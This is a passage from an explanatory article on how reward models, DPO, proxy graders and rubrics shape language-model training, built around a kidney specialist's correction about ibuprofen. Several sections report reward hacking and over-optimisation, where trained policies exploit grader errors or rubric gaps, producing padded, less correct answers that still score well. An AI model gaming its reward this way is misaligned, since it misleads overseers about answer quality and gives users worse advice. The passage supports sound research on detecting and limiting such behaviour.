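The specialist's correction also has no effect when none of the eight sampled answers asks about kidneys, or when all of them do. If none asks, no answer earns the points for asking, and if all ask, the points raise every score equally and disappear when the algorithm subtracts the mean. If the model starts out asking in 5% of its answers, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no kidney question, compared with 4% of groups of 64. When all the scores in a group are identical, every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is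 also zero, so implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when scores are nearly alike. If the two answers with the kidney question scored 0.01 higher than the others instead of 1 higher, and nothing else affected the scores, their advantage would still be about +1.73, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. In the exact solution, by contrast, the effect of a score difference grows exponentially with its size. A group in which no answer includes the kidney question also still produces a full-sized update, based on whatever else separates the scores, such as length.

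### What DPO does to the two answers

DPO avoids the sampling limit, since it trains on the specialist's two answers whether or not the policy would still write them. But its loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred answer's probability falls from 1% to 0.5% while the rejected one's falls from 2% to 0.2%. The preferred answer has gone from half as likely as the rejected one to two and a half times as likely, so the loss falls. But the model is less likely to give the answer the specialist chose, and 2.3 percentage points of probability have moved to answers she never saw.

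Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, they showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, averaged over ten runs, and some of it moved to "Yes". In a more realistic test, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

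Their analysis traces the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Removing the most similar pairs from the refusal data prevented the damage and worked better than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss. This conflicts with the earlier argument that the two answers in a specialist's correction should match on everything except the medical point, because training on a matched pair with DPO may make the answer she preferred less likely. The risk would be especially high for two answers that differ by one digit in a dose.

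Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer a further explanation in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all possible answers or only those in the dataset. Under the narrower penalty, if some answer outside the dataset scores at least as well, the best policy cuts the probability of each labelled answer to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original value. They propose another loss to counter this.

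*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers also fell sharply on test data, not just on the training pairs. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect" that tends to move the lost probability towards the answer the model was already most confident in. In the backache example, that could be another version of the plain ibuprofen answer. Reinforcement learning has some protection against this, because an answer that becomes more common also appears more often in the samples, where the reward model can give it a low score. Basic DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't sample new answers from the model during training.

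### Over-optimisation

The reward model can lower an answer's score only for faults it can detect. A policy trained against it for long enough tends to produce answers that score well for reasons other than quality. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse in the expert's judgement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs, and then optimised against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted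 its path:

best-of-N sampling: gold reward = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b log d)

Here a reflects the early gains and b the damage that builds up as the policy moves away from the initial policy. Under best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

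Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, of which two matter most here. One is random error. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent error, and both follow normal distributions, the share of any rise in the score that reflects real quality is

V_true / (V_true + V_error)

where each V is a variance. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. Error of this kind wastes effort but never makes answers worse, so it can't explain why the gold reward falls. They attribute the fall mainly to the other cause, extrapolation. Longer answers may really be better among those the labellers compared, for instance, and a reward model that learned this will go on favouring length well past the point where it helps.

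The pattern Gao and colleagues found also appears in later models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it across RLHF, DPO and methods that select answers after training. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

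Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this account. In a simplified model, they proved that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are candidates for a given prompt. The product pM is thus roughly the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. When K is small, the distance from the reference model limits the gain. Beyond that, the data is the limit, and further optimisation only risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They therefore recommend allowing a divergence that grows with log(pM).

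Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew very slowly with the amount of data, M. In one set of runs, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and leave tests with human labels and actual policy training to later work.

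### Why a specialist domain is exposed

The kidney specialist may have judged only a few dozen pairs about painkillers in a dataset of many thousands, so the reward model mostly extrapolates its scores on that subject from those pairs and from other people's judgments about other things. Early in training this may do little harm, because the policy still writes answers much like the ones she compared. Later, the policy may learn to score higher by asking about the kidneys, liver, heart and stomach, adding a warning after each, and never saying what to take for a bad back. She would reject such an answer at once, but the reference model never wrote one for her to judge, so the data contains no judgment against it.

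Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times didn't. This threshold applies to a whole dataset, so fifty labels from a specialist may still be useful in a large mixture. The reward model can learn from the other labels what a clear and relevant answer looks like, but it can't learn from them when to ask about kidneys if only the specialist labelled that.

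As a rough guide, the bound from Aouad and colleagues puts the largest possible gain at about 4.5 standard deviations of quality for a subject with 10,000 relevant comparisons, and about 3.3 for one with 100. The gain falls only modestly, but the divergence worth allowing, log(pM), halves from 9.2 to 4.6. Developers who set one β and one stopping point for the whole run could train too far on painkillers while the soup recipes are still improving, and the average over all prompts would hide the problem.

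The bound probably overstates the harm of having little data in one respect, because it treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, and some of those generalizations are correct. Both sets of experiments also averaged over a broad mixture of prompts, so they don't show where quality peaks in any particular specialist domain.

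### What penalties, ensembles and early stopping achieve

A stronger KL penalty limits how much the policy can exploit a mistake in the reward. In the exact solution, overrating an answer by half a point multiplies its odds by 2.7 at β = 0.5 and by 148 at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also finds that the effect of errors in the proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. But a stronger penalty also limits how much the policy learns of what the specialist intended to teach. In the running example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the share of answers that include the kidney question from nearly all to 28%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage from errors in the proxy without correcting them.

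That paper also notes that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty. Its examples are runs that train models for reasoning, including one with rule-based rewards. A program that checks a final answer is harder to exploit than a reward model trained on a few dozen judgments about painkillers, so the success of those runs is weak evidence that a developer could safely drop the penalty here.

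Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In the ideal case, two rounds at β = 0.5 end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.25, and five rounds end at the β = 0.1 policy, which asks about kidneys almost every time. A penalty that looks strict in each round can therefore let the policy move far from the original reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) nevertheless found that such resets did better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. It attributes this to each reset keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has proved accurate.

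An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. This reduces errors that differ from one model to another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier findings that ensembles work better when their members differ from initial training onwards, not just in the final fine-tuning. Even those ensembles don't eliminate the problem, because some errors are common to every member. If five reward models all learn from the specialist's one comparison, in which the better answer was also three times as long, all five may give longer answers higher scores. The developer couldn't then use their agreement as evidence of whether the specialist cared about length.

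Early stopping ends training before quality falls too far. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on image generation, notes that early stopping can leave a model under-trained, that penalties can slow both real and false improvement, and that ensembles take a lot of computation.

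The larger difficulty with early stopping is knowing when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see when the gold reward started to fall, but a developer sees only the proxy's score, which keeps rising. To find out when the answers about painkillers start to get worse, the developer would have to show the kidney specialist answers from several stages of training and ask which she prefers. Her new judgments could also be used to train the reward model further, if she has time to make enough of them.

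## How a few expert judgments are stretched with a proxy grader

The kidney specialist almost certainly won't have time to score enough answers to train the model directly. In the main experiment described below, training directly on an expert's scores required about 150,000 scores. At ten minutes an answer, that would take more than 12 years of full-time work.

Developers therefore use a proxy grader, a model that scores answers during training in the expert's place. The reward model described earlier is a proxy grader that outputs only a number. A language model can also serve as a proxy grader by writing an assessment of each answer and then giving a score. This kind of grader can learn from the expert's written reasons, which a comparison leaves out.

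### A test with a stand-in for the expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how many expert judgments such a grader needs. They used two tasks where no program can check whether the output is good. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to plan the first experiment for an AI alignment research project.

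Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert on the stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on the plans. The expert model critiqued each piece and then scored it out of 100. The proxy grader was the same small model as the policy, so it was a weaker judge than the expert, just as a developer's grader may know less about kidneys than the specialist.

Using a model as the expert let Ye and Benton find out what happens when the expert grades everything. Direct training on its scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They compared every cheaper method with this result, using a measure called performance gap recovered:

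PGR = (expert's score after the method − score before training) / (expert's score after direct training − score before training)

A PGR of 100% means that the cheaper method did as well as having the expert grade every answer.

The simplest method gave the small model the expert's grading instructions and trained the policy on the small model's scores. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). The policy over-optimised within a few hundred steps, and these figures are from just before the expert's score began to fall.

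### Updating the grader as the policy changes

To do better, Ye and Benton repeatedly stopped training and corrected the grader. With a rubric as the means of correction, the loop for stories went as follows:

1. The policy writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores some of them.
2. A strong model turns ten of these critiques into a rubric for the grader. The researchers generate 20 rubrics this way and keep the three whose scores best match the expert's on a separate set of stories.
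3. The policy trains for 50 steps on the combined scores from the three rubrics.
4. The expert grades 100 new stories. If its average score has fallen by a standard deviation or more, the loop returns to the first step. Otherwise the policy trains for another 50 steps.

The other main method fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and updated it with new critiques every few hundred steps. The table shows what share of the gap each method recovered and how many fewer expert judgments it needed than direct training.

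| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with rubrics | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, fewer critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the grader's original instructions. For stories, nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has trained against a grader, changing the grader's prompt does little to restore its judgment.

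Each story rubric needed only ten critiques, but choosing among the rubrics took 800 expert scores, and every check for over-optimisation took another 100. Little of the saving therefore came from needing fewer critiques to teach the grader. A developer working with the kidney specialist would likewise spend most of the specialist's time checking whether the grader could be trusted. The rubrics also came from the same model that played the expert. A human expert might write less useful ones, since Lin and colleagues found that experts' stated criteria did not help a model match the experts' scores.

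Fine-tuning worked much better but needed far more critiques. The smallest version for stories started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. With far fewer, the grader agreed with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 critiques alone would take the kidney specialist 500 hours.

### What the written feedback adds

Ye and Benton also trained a grader only on the expert's scores. It had as much data as the largest version of fine-tuning, yet the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. A grader trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores, given the same amount of data. If this also holds for human experts, they could critique answers without scoring them.

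The comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of her reasons. The score-only grader output a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, so some of their advantage may have come from reasoning before scoring. A fairer test would compare two graders that both write an assessment, only one of which saw the expert's critiques during training.

A further test showed why the expert has to see answers from later in training. Ye and Benton used the grader from each round of the story experiment to train a new policy from scratch. The second- and third-round graders recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained policy's stories, did not.

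### Predicting whether a grader will help

A developer would like to know whether a grader is good enough before spending money on training. Ye and Benton derived a simple test from the advantages that GRPO calculates. Suppose that one small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to the advantage the grader gives it, with η as the step size:

Δπ(y | x) ≈ η π(y | x) A_grader(x, y)

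The change in the expert's average score is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the expert's score for the answer:

Δ(expert's average score) ≈ η E[ R_expert(x, y) A_grader(x, y) ] = η E[ A_expert(x, y) A_grader(x, y) ]

The last step holds because the grader's advantages average zero for each prompt, so subtracting the expert's mean score does not change the average product. Dividing that product by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the advantages. If the correlation is positive, the policy should improve by the expert's judgment.

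The test was useful for choosing between similar graders, because rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually led to a better policy. But in later rounds the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was positive, and the formula overwhelmingly predicted improvement even when the stories were getting worse. Ye and Benton suggest that sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, may be a cause. The correlation is measured on answers the policy writes now, so it barely reflects a kind of answer that the policy is just beginning to write. A clean measurement also takes a lot of expert work, around a thousand scores.

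### How far the results carry over to people

The largest uncertainty is whether a human specialist would behave like Opus 4.1, the model used in her place. Its scores were somewhat inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when it graded the same story repeatedly, but it followed one set of instructions and was not affected by fatigue. It was also used both to train the grader and to judge the result. No people checked whether the stories had improved, so the experiment shows only how well a small model can learn a larger model's judgments.

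Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method with one or two random seeds, even though results varied significantly between seeds. They also had to choose when to stop the direct training that defined 100%, because the policy's outputs eventually lost their variety. Stopping earlier or later would have changed every percentage. The story experiments had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its reference model, and adding one might have delayed over-optimisation. These problems probably don't account for the difference between 35% and 80%, but they may account for smaller differences.

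### Choosing which answers the expert sees

Ye and Benton tested two ways of choosing the most informative examples for rubrics and prompts when a specialist can judge only a few answers, and neither was better than random selection. One method chose the stories on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, and the other chose those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Two prompts written from the same stories differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average.

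Selection looks more valuable in *RLTHF* (2025), by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, which applies it to preference pairs. A language model labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. They keep the labels with the most support, reverse those the scores contradict most strongly, and have people label the pairs ranked just above the reversed ones. They then train a new reward model on the cleaned data and repeat the process.

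Xu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, one of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness and one of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o labelled the pairs first. When humans labelled 6% of the conversation pairs, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. When they labelled 7% of the summary pairs, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Accuracy improved far less when humans labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

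Selection was only part of the method. The researchers also repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many doubtful machine labels. Without those two measures, five rounds of targeted labels raised accuracy on the conversations only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A few correct labels apparently had little effect while thousands of wrong ones remained. This also helps explain why Ye and Benton found no benefit from selection. They were choosing a handful of examples for a prompt and had no mislabelled dataset to repair.

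Repeating a specialist's label directly gives it more weight. Four copies of the backache pair contribute four times as much to the average loss as one. But eight copies worked less well than four, and Xu and colleagues warn that too much repetition can make the reward model overfit to a few cases.

The method finds machine labels that conflict with the general pattern of the other machine labels, so it can miss consistent errors that a specialist would catch. Suppose the language model prefers plain ibuprofen in every pair about painkillers. The reward model will learn this preference, and the method will treat those labels as safe because they match the reward model's predictions. Xu and colleagues have a person check a sample of the labels that look safest, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and could easily contain no painkiller questions. If the language model happened to label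 one pair correctly, that label would contradict the rest, and the method might reverse it without showing it to anyone. A developer who knows that the specialist understands kidneys should probably send her a random sample of painkiller questions as well as the ones flagged as doubtful.

### Rubrics as rewards

In Ye and Benton's experiment, one rubric covered every story. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own. A grader checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

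reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. Pitfall criteria have a weight of 0.9, which an answer earns by avoiding the mistake they describe.

The table applies this scheme to the man with the backache. The specialist compared the first two answers. The third explains that ibuprofen can harm diseased kidneys and suggests gentle exercise, but recommends the drug without asking him anything.

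| Criterion | Weight | Rejected answer | Preferred answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about kidney disease before recommending ibuprofen | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes | No |
| Explains why kidney disease matters | 0.7 (important) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests something other than medicine | 0.3 (optional) | No | No | Yes |
| Avoids general warnings about medicines | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes | No | Yes |
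| **Reward** | | **0.31** | **0.59** | **0.66** |

The rubric separately scores qualities that the comparison combined into one judgment. Removing the general warning from the preferred answer would raise its reward from 0.59 to 0.90, so training would favour the question and discourage the padding.

But the third answer scores higher than the one the specialist preferred, even though it fails the only essential criterion. In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a dangerous omission by meeting less important criteria. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward to any answer that fails an essential criterion, though a good answer would then get no reward if the grader wrongly failed it on one.

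Gunjal and colleagues also gave the grader all the criteria at once and had it produce a single score. This method did best overall, but how much each criterion counts then depends on the grader model.

The main medical experiment in "Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. GPT-4o wrote the criteria from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a grader's overall score without a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether an answer is concise, did worse than criteria written for each question.

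### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

HealthBench comes with criteria written by physicians, so Gunjal and colleagues could compare them with criteria written by a model. They trained policies on 3,500 of its questions and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9%. When the model wrote rubrics without seeing reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%, hardly better than the 31.7% for a policy trained with a grader that compared each answer with the reference and used no rubric.

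The gap of about one point between the physicians' rubrics and the model's is too small to matter, because what appears to be nearly the same set-up scored 35.9% in one of the paper's comparisons and 37.2% in another. The drop without reference answers is more informative, since it suggests that a model can turn a good answer into criteria but is worse at working them out by itself. The kidney specialist could therefore contribute by rewriting the backache answer and letting a model derive the rubric from her version.

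For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had people write a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Seven language models then judged which answer in each pair was better, first with rubrics they had written themselves and then with the human ones. The human rubrics raised the models' accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 54.6% to 82.9%.

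One of their examples closely resembles the backache case. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing information. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and penalises one that asks. A model-written rubric for the backache case might similarly check the ibuprofen dose but not whether the answer asks a question.

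This gap probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, and some models scored below 50% without a rubric. They also count a model's criterion as a hallucination if no human criterion matches it, though some unmatched criteria may be reasonable points that the people left out.

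In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports that most automatic methods could name more than half of the experts' criteria but not the values that a correct answer should contain. Its own method supplied both for 40.7% to 80.8% of criteria, depending on the test. A medical equivalent would be a criterion for checking that a dose is safe that doesn't state the safe dose. The grader would then have to know the dose already, although the rubric was supposed to provide it.

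A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2* (2026), a Qwen3 model judged pairs with 61.0% accuracy without a rubric, 74.7% with highly rated rubrics and 49.3% with poorly rated ones. Showing a model human-written rubrics for similar questions may help it write better ones. In *RubricRAG* (2026), retrieving such examples made generated rubrics more like those people had written for HealthBench, although similar wording doesn't guarantee that a rubric includes the important point.

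Model-written criteria do better in some fields. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote criteria that other models used to revise their writing. The revised texts scored as high as or slightly higher than those revised with human-curated criteria. This may be because a writing rubric depends less on specialist facts, so the model could manage without an expert.

Most of these studies compare rubrics by their wording or by how they score a fixed set of answers. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) proposes the more direct test of editing an answer to satisfy or violate one rubric, then scoring the result with the other. If a developer deleted the kidney question from an answer and the answer's score under a model-written rubric didn't change, they would know that the rubric was missing the specialist's point.

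### Training that satisfies the rubric and spoils the answer

Even a rubric written by the specialist can fail when a policy trains against it thousands of times. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The grader may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

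To measure the grader's mistakes, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader in medicine, all three rejected 39% of these marks early in training and 65% later. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to evaluate them in their main results, so some of their reported improvement may come from similar grading mistakes.

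The grader's most common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion. If the specialist wrote "asks about kidney disease and explains why it matters", an answer might get the points for the explanation alone. She could reduce this risk by splitting the criterion in two.

A better grader doesn't solve the second problem. After a policy was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, strong models that used the rubric preferred its answers to the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete than the original's, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

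Mahmoud and colleagues think the structure of the rubrics is a likely reason. About 90% of the weight was for containing something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The specialist can far more easily list what an answer about ibuprofen should mention than every way it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, removing pitfalls from the rubrics didn't change the scores, but a model had written those pitfalls, and the researchers suspect they were too vague.

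*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern using criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training. After training, the policy's coverage of the expected content rose by five percentage points, but the appropriateness of its answers fell by 28 points and it wrote four times as much. When a parent wrote that their baby had a fever, its answer was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

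A developer can watch for some of this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the policy's answers every 20 steps with a stronger model from another family and tracking the gap between its scores and the training grader's. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. When this difference stopped shrinking, the policy was close to its best by the stronger models' rubric scores. This could replace some of the checks that used up Ye and Benton's expert judgments. But the signal can't reveal criteria missing from the rubric. With the stronger grader, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, while judges without a rubric thought the answers had become worse.

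### From one case to a general criterion

The kidney specialist rejected one answer to a man who had said nothing about his kidneys. Once the developer turns her judgment into the criterion "asks about kidney disease before recommending ibuprofen", the grader also penalises an answer to a man who has said that his kidneys are healthy. With a fixed weight of 1.0, the question counts equally for a 75-year-old who takes several medicines and a 20-year-old with a sprained ankle. A yes-or-no check also gives the same score to a clear question at the start and the same question hidden in a list of nine.

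She could add exceptions and conditions, but she would have to think of them in advance, and graders misapply criteria with several parts most often. Writing a separate rubric for every prompt would keep more of the detail but use up the time the proxy grader was supposed to save. An advantage of a criterion over a preference label is that another kidney specialist can read it and object before training begins.

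Ye and Benton's experiments offer some evidence about what is lost. For one set of stories, they gave the grader a few of the expert's critiques for each writing prompt, either as complete examples or summarised in a rubric. The complete examples recovered about 35% of the gap, and the rubrics recovered very little. When a single grading prompt was used for every story, the rubrics did better, and the policy over-optimised against the examples faster than against the rubrics. For research plans, neither kind of prompt-specific guidance helped.

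## How far a correction spreads beyond the case that prompted it

If a developer turns the kidney specialist's judgment into a written criterion, they can choose which answers to grade with it. They can't make that choice with a preference label, so they have to check the model's answers to see where the correction took effect.

A correction's scope is the set of prompts to which it ought to apply. Under-spread means the model applies the correction only to near-copies of the original case. For example, it asks the next man with a backache about his kidneys but recommends naproxen for a sore knee without asking anything. Over-spread means the model applies the correction outside that scope, such as by adding a kidney warning to an answer about hay fever tablets. One model can do both, because asking the question and giving the warning are separate behaviours learned from the same label. Training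 harder on the specialist's comparison could therefore worsen the over-spread without fixing the under-spread.

### A test with five prompts

Suppose the specialist wants the model to ask about the user's kidneys before recommending ibuprofen or a closely related drug, unless the user has already answered that question. A developer could test for this with five prompts. The table shows how the model would be expected to respond to each prompt under each of the four lessons it could have learned from the backache pair.

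| Prompt | What she wants | "Ibuprofen is risky with kidney disease" | "Ask about kidneys before suggesting a painkiller" | "Add a warning to every drug answer" | "Write longer answers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "My lower back is sore. What can I take?" | Question | Perhaps a mention of the risk | Question | Warning | Longer |
| Same class of drug: "Would naproxen help my knee?" | Question | No change | Question | Warning | Longer |
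| Another painkiller: "Can I take paracetamol for a headache?" | No change | No change | Needless question | Warning | Longer |
| Kidneys known to be normal: "My back aches. My kidney tests were fine. What can I take?" | No question | No change | Needless question | Warning | Longer |
| Unrelated: "How do I make leek soup?" | No change | No change | No change | No change | Longer |

None of the four lessons produces the pattern she wants. The fact about ibuprofen spreads to too few prompts, and the rule about asking spreads to two prompts where she doesn't want it if the model follows it literally. Her actual rule covers a class of drugs and has an exception, and her one comparison contains no evidence of either.

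The developer would need to sample many answers from models trained with and without the correction. A hundred answers per model would be enough to clearly detect a rise from 5% to 28% in the share of answers with a kidney question, but reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take more than 2,000 per model.

No study described in this section followed one human expert's correction through RLHF and measured how far it spread. The studies instead used written instructions, whole sets of preference pairs, thousands of deliberately bad answers, or a mathematics problem that a program could mark, so each addresses only part of the question.

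### Keeping written feedback within its scope

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied feedback that a person gives as a single sentence. One of their examples asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone and no explanation. Their method, C3PO, builds a training set from the sentence in four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts to which the feedback might apply, then writes in-scope prompts for each, such as a request for a basic queue in Python.
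2. GPT-4 also writes near-scope prompts, which resemble those but shouldn't trigger the feedback. One asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
3. The researchers draw out-of-scope prompts from an existing dataset. One asks when the Haitian revolution began.
4. The model answers every prompt as it normally would. For the in-scope prompts, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback, and the revised answer counts as the preferred one.

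The model then trains on all three groups with the loss

L = L_DPO(in-scope pairs) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope answers) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope answers)

The DPO term trains the model to favour the revised answers over the originals. The two SFT terms apply supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers, which penalises it for drifting from them. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂, which determine how strong that penalty is.

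Stephan and colleagues also derived the optimal policy for the DPO term. It is proportional to π⁻ (π⁺/π⁻)^(1/β), where π⁻ gives the probabilities of the original answers and π⁺ those of the revised ones. At β = 1 this is π⁺, so the model learns to write in one attempt what it previously wrote after revision. A smaller β exaggerates the change. Suppose 5% of the original answers and 90% of the revised ones include a question about kidneys, and they are otherwise alike. Under the optimal policy, 90% of answers include the question at β = 1 and 99.9% at β = 0.5.

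The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The in-scope score in the table, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback. The out-of-scope score is the average size of the change on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, and zero is ideal. The overall score is the average of the in-scope score and one minus the out-of-scope score.

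| Method | In scope | Out of scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, plus unchanged answers outside the scope | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

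A model whose answers didn't change would score 0.5 overall, so DPO on the in-scope pairs alone did worse than ignoring the feedback. This training appears to have changed irrelevant answers more than relevant ones, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because changes in opposite directions cancel in the in-scope score but add up in the out-of-scope score. Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO followed the feedback somewhat less closely but cut the unwanted change by 70%.

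Constraining the model's behaviour outside the feedback's scope too tightly can also weaken the correction itself. When Stephan and colleagues trained the model to match its original probabilities for every token of the out-of-scope answers, instead of just training it on those answers, it followed the feedback much less on prompts where the feedback applied.

These figures come from early 2024, and a current model would probably judge relevance better. For the kidney specialist, it matters more that GPT-4 sets the scope of the feedback, rather than the person who gives it. Much of the test feedback concerned style, such as using more metaphors, and its wording made the scope fairly clear. If the specialist wrote "ask about kidney disease before recommending ibuprofen", GPT-4 might put a naproxen question among the near-scope prompts, and the SFT term would then train the model not to ask.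 She could prevent this by checking the generated prompts, which would take far less time than judging answers.

The researchers also added together the weight changes learned from two pieces of feedback. In ten such pairs, the combined model followed both pieces about as well as separate models did. Hundreds of corrections within one field of medicine might interfere with each other more.

### Carrying a reward into a new domain

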